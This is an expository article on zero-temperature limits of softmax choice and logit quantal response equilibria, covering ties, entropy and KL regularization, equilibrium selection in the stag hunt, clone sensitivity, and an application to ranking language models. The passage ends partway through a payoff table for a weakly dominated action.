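# Zero-temperature limits of quantal response and softmax policies

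## Softmax choice, temperature and the zero-temperature limit

An exact maximizer always picks an action with the highest value. A softmax agent picks better actions more often than worse ones but gives every action some chance, and a number called the temperature sets how large that chance is. At a very high temperature, the agent picks almost uniformly at random. As the temperature falls towards zero, its behaviour approaches exact maximization. Economists and psychologists use the rule to model people who make mistakes, and machine-learning researchers use it to build programs that keep exploring. The rule has different names in different fields, including the Boltzmann distribution, the Gibbs map and the logit choice rule (Gao and Pavel, 2017, *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*).

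The zero-temperature limit is the behaviour that a softmax agent approaches as its temperature goes to zero. For a single choice with one best action, this limit is the same as exact maximization. When there are several exact solutions, the two can differ because the limit may be only one of those solutions. Some properties of exact maximizers also fail for softmax agents at every positive temperature.

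### The rule, with three actions

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action. Write u(a) for the value of action a and τ for the temperature. The softmax policy chooses a with probability

p(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ exp(u(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Many authors use the precision λ = 1/τ instead. Adding 100 to every value leaves the probabilities alone, while multiplying every value by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten. A temperature of 0.2 therefore means little until one knows the units of payoff.

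Suppose an agent has three actions, A, B and C, worth 1, 1 and 0. The formula gives A and B a probability of 1/(2 + exp(−1/τ)) each, and C the remaining probability.

| Temperature τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| 0.2 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.0034 |
| 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000000001 |

In the limit, softmax plays A and B with equal probability. An argmax policy, which uses only actions of highest value, can always play A, always play B, or mix them 70 to 30, and each of these earns exactly 1. Gao and Pavel point out that the argmax of a list with ties is a set of policies, so getting a single answer requires a tie-breaking rule. Softmax already includes such a rule, since its limit gives tied actions equal probability.

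That rule depends on how one counts the actions. If the list includes an exact duplicate of A, each of the three tied entries has probability one third in the limit, so the total probability of A and its duplicate is two thirds, up from one half for A alone.

### Softmax as maximization with noisy payoffs

The softmax rule has its origins in experiments on perception. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes studies in which subjects judged which of two lights or sounds was more intense, and answered more randomly when the difference was small. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the relative odds of choosing between two options should not depend on what other options are available. When all probabilities are positive, Luce's Choice Axiom implies that each option has a positive weight and is chosen with probability proportional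 to that weight. In softmax, the weight is exp(u(a)/τ).

An agent who maximizes without error, but over payoffs with random noise added, chooses with exactly the same probabilities. The noise must follow the Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Holman and Marley. With a temperature added, the proof is as follows.

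Give each action an independent Gumbel draw g(a), and let the agent choose the action with the largest u(a) + τg(a). A Gumbel draw is minus the logarithm of a standard exponential waiting time Y(a). Dividing by τ and writing w(a) = exp(u(a)/τ), the agent is looking for the largest log(w(a)/Y(a)), which is to say the smallest Y(a)/w(a). But Y(a)/w(a) is itself an exponential waiting time, with rate w(a). The choice has become a race between alarm clocks that ring at different rates, and the probability that clock a rings first is

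∫ w(a) exp(−y Σ w(b)) dy = w(a) / Σ w(b),

with y running from zero to infinity. This is the softmax formula. Programmers use the result in reverse: *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) covers algorithms that draw a softmax sample by adding Gumbel noise and taking the maximum.

Yellott found noise distributions other than the Gumbel distribution that reproduce Luce's rule for choices between two options, but only the Gumbel reproduces it for choices among three options as well.

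The economist Daniel McFadden applied this model to consumer decisions. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), he observes that one person whose tastes fluctuate is formally equivalent to a population of maximizers with fixed but different tastes, sampled one at a time. Observed softmax frequencies therefore do not show whether anyone made a mistake. He also reports Gérard Debreu's objection that the rule gives too much probability to options that people see as near copies. In McFadden's example, subjects are indifferent between a pony and a bicycle, and then a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour. One would expect the pony's probability to stay at a half, but Luce's rule reduces it to a third. Lowering the temperature does not help, because the three options remain tied.

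The even split between tied alternatives at zero temperature comes from the softmax formula, which gives equal weights to equal values at every positive temperature. Luce's axiom alone does not require it. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) allows probabilities of zero and proves that a choice rule then satisfies the axiom exactly when it picks optimal alternatives and breaks ties among them consistently, so a 70 to 30 split between two optimal alternatives is also allowed.

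### Softmax as reward plus entropy

The other derivation has no noise in the payoffs. The agent chooses a whole policy π, and gets a bonus for spreading its choices. Entropy measures the spread: H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is zero for a certain choice and log n for a uniform choice among n actions. The agent maximizes

Σ π(a)u(a) + τH(π).

To solve this, define the soft value V = τ log Σ exp(u(b)/τ). The softmax formula rearranges to u(a) = V + τ log p(a). Substituting this for u(a), the objective becomes

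V − τ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from p, which measures how far π is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so p is the unique best policy and the highest attainable total is V.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives a more general version by the same kind of substitution. Let π₀ be a reference policy, such as a model's behaviour before further training. The KL-regularized objective is expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence of π from π₀, which penalizes the agent for moving away from π₀. Its unique maximizer chooses a with probability proportional to π₀(a) exp(u(a)/τ). When π₀ is uniform, the penalty equals τ log n minus the entropy bonus, so the solution is ordinary softmax. Dymetman traces the formula through control theory and reinforcement learning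 to the tuning of language models, and writes that researchers there largely rediscovered it.

The reference policy changes how ties are broken. Suppose A and B tie for the highest reward, and π₀ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then A is twice as likely as B at every temperature, and their probabilities approach two thirds and one third as the temperature goes to zero. An action with zero probability under π₀ is never chosen, whatever its reward.

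### How much a single choice can lose

Two bounds follow quickly. The first concerns lost value. Since softmax maximizes reward plus τ times entropy, it does at least as well on that total as the policy that always plays a best action, which has no entropy and earns the maximum. Hence

max u − Σ p(a)u(a) ≤ τH(p) ≤ τ log n.

In the three-action example at τ = 0.2, the bound on the loss is 0.22 and the actual loss is 0.0034. With a reference policy π₀, the same comparison gives a bound of τ log(1/π₀(a)), where a is a best action, so the bound loosens as π₀ gives that action less probability.

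The other bound applies to a particular inferior action. If action b is worse than the best action by Δ, the ratio of b's softmax probability to the best action's is exactly exp(−Δ/τ), so the probability of b is at most exp(−Δ/τ). With Δ = 1 and τ = 0.2, this bound is about 1/148.

These odds are for a single bad action, so whether a temperature counts as low depends on the number of alternatives as well as on the payoffs. Suppose one action is worth 1 and a million are worth 0. At τ = 0.1 the good action is about 22,000 times as likely as any single bad one, yet the bad ones together have 98 per cent of the probability. They have more than half of it at any temperature above 1/log(1,000,000), or about 0.072. At τ = 0.05 their share is down to 0.2 per cent.

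### Games and decisions over time

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma used by Goeree and colleagues, mutual cooperation gives each player 7, mutual defection gives each player 4, and a lone defector gets 12 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

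A logit quantal response equilibrium (logit QRE) replaces each best response with a softmax response to the other players' actual choice probabilities. It is a fixed point: the probabilities that players respond to are the ones that their responses produce. In the same game, if the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating costs 4 + p. A symmetric logit QRE at precision 0.4 (a temperature of 2.5) must therefore solve

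p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.4(4 + p))),

which gives about 0.16. At precision 4 the solution is close to one in ten million.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and proved that it exists. They also showed that as the error vanishes, logit QRE approach only a subset of the Nash equilibria, and that in generic games (all but exceptional payoff combinations) the principal branch leads to just one. This branch is the continuous path of logit QRE that starts from uniform play at infinite temperature.

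A Markov decision process is the standard model of one agent acting over time, made up of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. For example, a robot in a maze decides at each junction where to turn and earns a reward of 1 at the exit. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth 0.35 today. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the version in which the agent also receives an entropy bonus at every step. The value of a state is then the soft value of its actions instead of the value of its best action.

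For A, B and C at τ = 0.2, the soft value is 1.14. No action has a payoff above 1, and the difference comes from the entropy bonus. The soft value can also be interpreted through the noise model. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, shows that the expected payoff of the best noisy option is the log-sum-exp of the values plus Euler's constant, about 0.577. At temperature τ, this becomes the soft value plus 0.577τ. With n actions, the soft value lies between the true maximum and the maximum plus τ log n. Gao and Pavel prove this bound in one line, and *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) restates it for decision processes. The bound applies to a single choice. Over many steps the errors can add up, and *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) analyses by how much.

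### Why the limit can be singular

A limit is singular when some property holds at zero temperature but fails at all small positive temperatures, or the reverse. The limit in the three-action example is singular because infinitely many policies are optimal at zero temperature, none of which uses C, while at every positive temperature the regularized objective has exactly one optimal policy, which does use C. The singularity does not appear in the payoff, which approaches 1 smoothly.

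*Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) states that the entropy bonus makes a policy treat equally attractive actions equally, and that the regularized problem becomes exactly standard reinforcement learning as the temperature goes to zero. The limiting policy still treats these actions equally, although the standard objective does not reward it for doing so.

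In a near-tie where A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.01, the agent still plays A about 45 per cent of the time at τ = 0.05, but almost never at τ = 0.001. The limiting policy therefore depends on whether the gap or the temperature goes to zero first. Taking the gap to zero first gives an even split, while taking the temperature to zero first gives B all the probability.

How the temperature falls can also affect the limiting policy. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a scheme that estimates action values at one temperature while choosing actions at a higher one. As both temperatures go to zero, the policy converges to a different limit from the one the usual method reaches.

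Softmax at low temperature raises three separate questions. The first is which exact solution is the limit. With A, B and C, it is the even split. The second is which exact solutions the limit misses. For example, the policy "always play A" is optimal, but softmax with those payoffs and a uniform reference never comes near it. The third is which statements hold only above or only below some positive temperature, as with the million bad actions and the figure of 0.072. Answering one question does not answer the others, so someone who knows the limit exactly may still know very little about an agent at τ = 0.1.

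### Trained models and theorems about maximizers

Many trained models are not designed to be exact maximizers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and users commonly receive a sample from them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of further training, scores responses with a model of human preferences and penalizes KL divergence from the earlier model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this training approximates a target distribution, which is the earlier model's distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Even perfect training would therefore produce a stochastic policy. Actual training only approximates that target because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the program samples some responses, scores them and updates the model, rather than listing every response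 to compute the exact maximizer.

Many theorems are about agents that maximize exactly. Nash equilibrium assumes such agents, and so do results about optimal policies in decision processes. A softmax agent also maximizes exactly if its objective is taken to be noisy payoffs or reward plus entropy, but the theorems then apply to that altered objective, and their conclusions about the original reward need a separate argument.

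The odds bound supplies that argument only in some cases. Suppose a theorem proves that no optimal policy gives response b, because b scores 1 less than the best response. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, b is about 22,000 times less likely than the best response. But if b were a million times more likely than the best response under the reference model, it would still be about 45 times more likely under the softmax policy.

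## A two-player coordination game: which equilibrium the limit selects

Two hunters each choose, without consulting the other, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who chooses Stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, and a hunter who chooses Hare always gets 3. This game, called a stag hunt, is a common example of a coordination game because each player does best by matching the other, and they can match on either action.

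The game has three Nash equilibria. Two are strict, meaning that a player who switches alone does worse. If both hunters choose Stag, a hunter who switches alone lowers his payoff from 4 to 3. If both choose Hare, a hunter who switches alone lowers his payoff from 3 to 0. In the third equilibrium, each hunter chooses Stag with probability 3/4. Stag and Hare then both give an average payoff of 3, so neither hunter can gain by changing strategy.

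The definition of Nash equilibrium does not rank the three equilibria. Softmax players whose temperature falls from a high level end up at mutual Hare, even though both would earn more at mutual Stag.

### The branches of the stag hunt

If the other hunter plays Stag with probability p, the advantage of Stag over Hare is 4p − 3. In a symmetric logit QRE both hunters use the same p, and it must reproduce itself:

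p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4p − 3)/τ)).

This game has no asymmetric logit QRE. Each hunter's probability of Stag rises with the other's, so if one hunter played Stag more often than the other, the second would have to play Stag more often than the first, which is a contradiction.

The equation is awkward to solve for p but easy to solve for the temperature:

τ = (4p − 3) / log(p/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is negative for p between 1/2 and 3/4, but temperature cannot be negative. The solutions therefore form two separate curves, one with p below 1/2 and one with p above 3/4.

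The lower curve is the principal branch. At infinite temperature p is 1/2, so Stag's expected payoff is only 2. Lowering the temperature slightly makes both hunters favour Hare, which reduces Stag's expected payoff further. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of Stag falls to zero, so the limiting logit equilibrium, which is the zero-temperature end of the principal branch, is mutual Hare.

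| Temperature τ | Principal branch | Upper curve, end near 3/4 | Upper curve, end near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.282 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.059 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | none | none |
| 0.25 | 0.000006 | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 0.1 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.782 | 0.99995 |

The upper curve exists only at temperatures up to about 0.279, where p is about 0.925. At each lower temperature it contains two solutions. As the temperature falls to zero, one converges to mutual Stag and the other to the mixed equilibrium. Above 0.279, mutual Stag has no noisy counterpart, although it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

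To see why, suppose τ = 0.3 and a hunter's partner is certain to play Stag. A softmax hunter then plays Stag with probability 0.966. The response to a partner who plays Stag with that probability is 0.947, and the response to 0.947 is 0.932. Each hunter's errors make Stag less attractive to the other, which leads to more errors. The ninth response falls below 3/4, where Hare becomes the better action, and the eleventh is below 0.01. At τ = 0.25, the responses instead settle at 0.972.

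At τ = 0.1, two hunters who each play Stag 99.995 per cent of the time are also in a logit QRE, so they need not switch to Hare even though mutual Hare is the limiting logit equilibrium. The principal branch describes players who start out very noisy and whose beliefs about each other stay correct as the noise falls. The equilibrium equation does not cover dynamics, such as how long noisy learners would stay near either equilibrium.

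### Why one can follow a branch

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that limits of logit QRE are Nash equilibria. This follows from the odds bound for a single choice. If an action were worse than another in the limit, it would already be worse by some fixed amount close to the limit, so its odds against the better action would go to zero. All three Nash equilibria of the stag hunt are such limits, but only mutual Hare lies on the principal branch.

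A logit QRE has one equation for each free probability, and the precision λ = 1/τ is one extra unknown, so the solutions normally form smooth curves. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, proves that they do for almost all payoffs, and that the curves neither cross nor stop partway. When λ is close to zero, the players hardly react to each other, so there is exactly one solution. The branch that starts there cannot return to its start or stop at an intermediate temperature, so it continues to infinite precision, where it reaches a Nash equilibrium.

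The temperature does not always fall steadily along such a curve. The upper curve of the stag hunt has a turning point at 0.279, and principal branches in other games can have turning points too. A program that lowered the temperature in fixed steps would lose the curve there, so numerical methods follow the curve itself and let the temperature rise where necessary. Turocy's *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) shows how to do this efficiently. The game theory software Gambit uses a procedure based on Turocy's. At each step, it predicts the next point from the curve's differential equations and then corrects it with Newton's method.

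McKelvey and Palfrey's uniqueness result holds for generic games, which excludes games whose payoffs happen to balance. If Hare's payoff were 2 instead of 3, p = 1/2 would solve the equation at every temperature, because Stag and Hare would be equally good against a partner who plays each half the time. Two more solution curves would split off from p = 1/2 at τ = 1, so tracing the branch could lead to any of the three equilibria. The limit is mutual Hare if Hare's payoff is 2.01 and mutual Stag if it is 1.99.

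Symmetric games need a separate check because they are a vanishingly small part of all games, so a theorem about almost all games might fail for every one of them. Zhang gives a symmetric game in which two players earn 1 each if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Choosing each action with equal probability is a logit QRE at every temperature, but the branch splits at τ = 0.5 and leads to all three equilibria. Zhang therefore follows only the equilibria in which both players use the same strategy, which gives a unique limit in almost all symmetric games. In the stag hunt, the explicit formula for τ already shows that the principal branch never splits.

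Mutual Stag has its own branch because it is a regular equilibrium. Roughly, an equilibrium is regular if unused actions are strictly worse than used ones and the probabilities solving the indifference conditions change only slightly when payoffs do. An equilibrium that is not regular may have no branch. Near mutual Stag at a low temperature, the partner's errors are too rare to change which action is best, so a nearby logit QRE exists. Near the mixed equilibrium, softmax hunters play Stag three times as often as Hare only if Stag is better by about τ log 3, which raises p from 3/4 by about 0.27τ.

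Every regular equilibrium is thus the zero-temperature end of some curve. One of them is the end of the principal branch, and the others must be joined in pairs by other curves, as mutual Stag and the mixed equilibrium are. Zhang proves that in almost all two-player, two-action coordination games, the principal branch does not lead to the mixed equilibrium, so it must lead to one of the two pure equilibria.

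### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already proposed a way to choose between two such equilibria. Their method multiplies the amounts the two players would each lose by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In the stag hunt, a hunter who alone deviates from mutual Stag loses 1, so the product is 1. A hunter who alone deviates from mutual Hare loses 3, so the product is 9, and mutual Hare is risk dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where both players choose the action with the higher expected payoff against a partner who plays each action half the time.

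Harsanyi and Selten also proposed a tracing procedure, in which players start from a common guess about each other's behaviour and gradually replace it with each other's actual behaviour. Turocy observed that the principal branch has a similar interpretation. He also claimed that the branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game, for any response rule that satisfies a monotonicity property.

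The claim holds for symmetric coordination games such as the stag hunt but fails in general. Zhang traces the error to Turocy's proof, which used a stronger condition than risk dominance, namely that each player's equilibrium action is the better one when the other player plays both actions with equal probability. Zhang and Hofbauer published the corrected result in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (2016).

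### The selection condition when players differ

Take any two-player, two-action coordination game and call its pure equilibria 1 and 2. Let a₁ and a₂ be what the row player, Ann, loses by leaving each of them alone, and let b₁ and b₂ be the same losses for the column player, Bob. In these terms, Zhang and Hofbauer's condition is that the principal branch leads to equilibrium 1 if

a₁b₁ > a₂b₂ and a₁ + b₁ > a₂ + b₂,

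and to equilibrium 2 if both inequalities are reversed. The product inequality is risk dominance. The sum inequality concerns the start of the branch. When both players mix evenly, Ann's advantage from action 1 is (a₁ − a₂)/2 and Bob's is (b₁ − b₂)/2, so the sum shows which way the two of them move on balance when the temperature first comes down from infinity.

Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, derive the same conditions in a different way. They leave the noise unspecified and ask which pairs of choice probabilities are possible if both players respond to payoff differences in the same way. In a game with two actions each, the player with more at stake must then pick the better action more reliably. When the product and the sum agree, the pairs that meet this condition connect even play to exactly one Nash equilibrium, the risk-dominant one.

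The equilibrium with the larger product may not have the larger sum. Suppose Ann and Bob get nothing if they fail to match, equilibrium 1 gives Ann 14 and Bob 7, and equilibrium 2 gives Ann 26 and Bob 3. The products are 98 and 78, so equilibrium 1 is risk dominant. The sums are 21 and 29, and with logit noise the principal branch leads to equilibrium 2, which has the larger sum.

To find the exact boundary for logit players one needs three numbers. Let q = a₂/(a₁ + a₂), which is the probability of action 1 by Bob that makes Ann indifferent, let p = b₂/(b₁ + b₂) be the corresponding probability for Bob's indifference, and let c = (b₁ + b₂)/(a₁ + a₂) be the size of Bob's stakes relative to Ann's. The limit switches from one equilibrium to the other at payoffs where the principal branch touches the other curve. Zhang expands this boundary as a series whose first terms are

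q − 1/2 = −√c (p − 1/2) − (√c − c√c)/6 × (p − 1/2)³.

For p = 0.3 and c = 0.25, he puts the boundary at q = 0.6005. Equilibrium 1 stays risk dominant up to q = 0.7, so for q between these values the limit is the equilibrium that is not risk dominant. The game of Ann and Bob, with q = 0.65, is one of these cases.

The limit selects equilibrium 2 in that game because Ann's payoffs are larger. At a given temperature, a player with more at stake makes fewer errors, so Ann starts to favour action 2 while Bob is still choosing almost at random. Multiplying all of Bob's payoffs by four leaves every Nash equilibrium unchanged. It also leaves risk dominance unchanged, because both products grow by the same factor. But the sums become 42 and 38, and the limit switches to equilibrium 1. Dividing Bob's temperature by four would have the same effect. The limit therefore depends on the relative size of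 the two players' payoff units, or of their noise levels, which has no role in Nash equilibrium.

With three actions the results get harder to predict. Zhang gives a symmetric game in which the row player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Any outcome in which both players choose the same action is a strict equilibrium. Action 1 is the best response to an opponent who plays it at least half the time, and many other selection methods select the equilibrium that meets this condition. Action 3 is the best response to an opponent who plays all actions equally often. Yet the principal branch, as computed by Gambit, ends at action 2. At high temperatures, players begin to favour action 3, which lowers the payoff to action 1 more than the payoff to action 2. Once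 action 1 is rare, action 2 earns more than action 3.

### Other kinds of noise

The selection of Hare in the stag hunt does not depend on the logit formula. The argument assumes only that each hunter's choice probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs and that each plays the better action more than half the time. The hunters can have different noise levels. If neither plays Stag more than half the time, Hare is better for both, so in any such equilibrium both play Stag less than half the time. A path of equilibria that starts at even play and moves into this region therefore cannot leave it, and mutual Hare is the only Nash equilibrium there. The ceiling of 0.279 is specific to the logit rule and would change with another noise distribution.

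In asymmetric games, Friedman and Mauersberger's result covers every response rule in their class only where the product and the sum agree. That class includes any rule based on independent, identically distributed payoff noise. Where the product and the sum disagree, different noise distributions can select different equilibria. Zhang calculated the boundary for six response rules, including logit, normally distributed noise and the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. All six boundaries have the same leading term, −√c (p − 1/2), and the ones he computed numerically for c = 0.25 all lie close to that line.

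One of the six has an exact formula. In the logarithmic game, which Harsanyi introduced in 1973, players receive a bonus proportional to log(x(1 − x)) for playing an action with probability x, so that certainty is infinitely costly. The limit is then equilibrium 1 whenever

√a₁ + √b₁ > √a₂ + √b₂.

For p = 0.3 and c = 0.25, this rule puts the boundary at q = 0.6016, compared with 0.6005 for logit. In the game of Ann and Bob, the two sums are 6.39 and 6.83, so the rule also selects equilibrium 2. Zhang recommends it as a quick estimate for other noise distributions, and it should select the wrong equilibrium only in games near the boundary.

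All these results assume a fixed list of actions. The list itself has a larger effect than the shape of the noise.

### Copies of the same action

Suppose both hunters have k versions of Stag, say k different paths to the same meadow, and any version chosen by one hunter succeeds with any version chosen by the other. Write P for the total probability of all the versions together. Each version has the same softmax weight, so

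P / (1 − P) = k exp((4P − 3)/τ).

At infinite temperature each of the k + 1 actions is equally likely, so the branch starts at P = k/(k + 1). Stag's advantage over Hare is then 4k/(k + 1) − 3, which is positive when k > 3.

| Versions of Stag | P at infinite temperature | P at τ = 1 | Limiting logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.059 | Hare |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.158 | Hare |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.750 | none is unique |
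| 4 | 0.800 | 0.863 | Stag |

With four versions of Stag, the limit is mutual Stag. At τ = 1, the probability of going for the stag is about fifteen times as high as with one version, although the payoffs and the choice between stag and hare are the same. With three versions, P = 3/4 solves the equation at every temperature, and another curve of solutions crosses this one at τ = 0.75, so the game is not generic.

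In a game, extra copies of an action can change which equilibrium the players reach, and so what they earn, whereas in a single decision, extra copies of a tied action change how the limit divides probability among optimal actions. Four copies of Stag have the same effect as a single Stag with a KL penalty whose reference policy gives Stag a probability of 0.8.

Adding an action that isn't a copy of an existing one can also change the limit. Zhang (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, proves that in a symmetric two-player game one can make any strict equilibrium the limit by adding a single strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. An example in his thesis starts with two actions. Action 1 earns 5 against itself and 2 against action 2, while action 2 earns 1 against action 1 and 4 against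 itself. Against an opponent who plays both actions equally often, action 1 earns 3.5 on average and action 2 earns 2.5, and the limit is action 1. The added action 3 earns 0, 2 and 6 against actions 1, 2 and 3, while action 1 earns 0 against it and action 2 earns 7. Action 2 earns more than action 3 whatever the opponent plays, so an exact maximizer would never play action 3. But noisy players do play it at high temperatures, which makes action 2 more valuable. Against an opponent who plays all three actions equally often, action 2 earns 4 on average and action 1 earns 2.33, and the limit switches to action 2.

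An exact maximizer can delete a strictly dominated action before analysing a game, because doing so leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. But deleting it can change which equilibrium the logit limit selects. The action's probability falls to zero as the temperature does, but at positive temperatures the action still affects the path of logit equilibria. Zhang does not regard this as purely a defect. He cites 1990 laboratory work by Cooper and colleagues in which strictly dominated actions affected which equilibrium people reached, even though they were not part of that equilibrium. Zhang also credits Hilbe with showing that every differentiable quantal response rule is sensitive to copies of actions, so switching to another such rule would not remove that sensitivity.

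### Repairs

The simplest fix is to merge identical actions before starting. This works for the paths to the meadow, but someone has to recognize the copies, and when thousands of actions differ slightly, it may be unclear which ones count as copies.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) met this problem when ranking language models in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena let users submit prompts and compare two models' answers, then give each model an Elo score, a rating based on its average results. If many users submit similar prompts, models that do well on those prompts rise in the ranking. Liu and colleagues instead propose a game with three players. One player chooses a prompt and gets a higher payoff when it separates the two models' answers. The other two each choose a model, and their payoffs depend on whose answer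 is better. A model's rating is what a player would gain or lose by switching to that model at an equilibrium of the game.

Such a game has many equilibria, so the rating method needs a rule for choosing one, and the limiting logit equilibrium is a natural candidate. But duplicated prompts would shift the starting point of the branch, as the extra paths did in the stag hunt, so Liu and colleagues replace uniform play with a starting point that treats copies as one action. They find it by maximizing what they call affinity entropy, a measure of spread that accounts for how similar the actions are.

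In the stag hunt with k versions of Stag, set the similarity of two versions to 1 and the similarity of Stag and Hare to 0. The simplest form of affinity entropy is then

1 − P² − (1 − P)²,

whatever the value of k. Its maximum is at P = 1/2. Ordinary entropy has its maximum at P = k/(k + 1). If the players now pay a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy that has P = 1/2, the factor k disappears from the equation for P. The hunters are back on the original branch, which ends at mutual Hare however many paths there are.

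Liu and colleagues tested the method on 500 prompts and the answers of 17 language models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added up to 500 redundant prompts chosen to make Gemini 1.5 Pro look bad. Its Elo rank had dropped sharply by the time they had added 250, but it stayed first throughout under the ratings based on affinity entropy. When they repeated the calculation with ordinary entropy, the equilibrium ratings changed as prompts were added, so a unique equilibrium was not enough by itself to keep the ratings stable. The equilibrium their method found was also risk dominant among 128 mixed equilibria of the game.

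The test is good evidence that the ranking resists duplicates, but it doesn't reliably show which model was best, because the first-place model was also the judge. Liu and colleagues warn that it may prefer its own answers. The guarantee covers only exact copies. With near-copies, the rankings changed gradually in their experiments, and the result depends on how the user measures similarity.

Liu and colleagues also tried the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws actions for all the players from a joint distribution, and no player would gain by committing to another strategy before seeing the draw. Any mixture of two such equilibria is also one, so maximizing a suitable entropy selects a single equilibrium without tracing a branch from high temperature. The choice of entropy still matters, because ordinary entropy again depends on the number of copies. With affinity entropy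 the ratings were stable, but the top three models tied for first. Liu and colleagues also point to concurrent work by Marris and colleagues that needs no entropy because it avoids selecting an equilibrium.

Clone-invariance does not remove the effect of dominated actions. In Zhang's example, action 3 is not a copy of another action, since it earns less than action 2 against every opponent. If a similarity measure treats all three actions as distinct, each still starts with probability one third, and action 3 still moves the limit from action 1 to action 2.

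## A congestion game and a weakly dominated action: equilibria the limit cannot reach

All three Nash equilibria of the stag hunt are limits of logit QRE, but other games have Nash equilibria that no sequence of logit QRE approaches. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (Kets and Voorneveld, 2007) works out the example of the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two options and each wants to be in the smaller group.

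In the smallest version, three commuters each choose between two identical roads, A and B. A commuter gets 1 if she has a road to herself, 0 if all three take the same road, and something in between if she shares with one other commuter. The exact value in between does not matter.

This game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. In one of them, each of the three commuters independently takes A or B with probability one half. In all the others, one commuter takes A, another takes B, and the third mixes in any proportion. The third commuter shares the road with one other commuter whether she takes A or B, so a 70 to 30 mix earns her as much as always taking A.

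Kets and Voorneveld prove that logit QRE approach only some of these equilibria as the temperature falls to zero. The limits are the equilibrium in which all three commuters mix evenly, those in which two take different roads and the third mixes evenly, and the pure equilibria, in which two share a road and one drives alone. If two commuters take different roads and the third mixes 70 to 30, the profile is still a Nash equilibrium but not a limit of logit QRE.

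### Why the mix must be even

Write p, q and r for the probabilities that commuters 1, 2 and 3 take road A. Commuter 3 gains from choosing A when both others are on B, and loses when both are on A. Her average advantage from A is therefore

(1 − p)(1 − q) − pq = 1 − p − q.

Suppose logit QRE approached an equilibrium with commuter 1 on A, commuter 2 on B and commuter 3 mixing with some r strictly between 0 and 1. Commuter 1 would then lose 1 − r by switching roads, and commuter 2 would lose r. Both losses are positive, so the odds bound for a single choice implies that commuter 1 takes the wrong road with probability roughly exp(−(1 − r)/τ), and commuter 2 with probability roughly exp(−r/τ).

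Commuter 3's advantage from A is the first of these error probabilities minus the second, so it is exponentially small in 1/τ. The softmax rule divides this advantage by τ, but the advantage shrinks much faster than τ does, so the ratio goes to zero. The probability of each action therefore approaches one half, so r must be one half.

For example, if commuter 3 stays at 70 per cent while the other two respond, her own softmax response to their errors would be 61 per cent at τ = 0.1 and 51 per cent at τ = 0.05. At τ = 0.02 it would differ from 50 per cent by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

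This argument does not apply to the pure equilibria. If commuters 1 and 3 share road A, either would still share a road after switching, so neither faces a fixed loss that would keep errors rare. Each has a reason to stay only because the other sometimes errs. At τ = 0.1, in a logit QRE near this equilibrium, each of the two takes the other road 16 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.01 the figure is still 3.4 per cent, so the QRE approaches the pure equilibrium slowly.

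### A weakly dominated action

The same mechanism works in a game with two players and two actions. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays T | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
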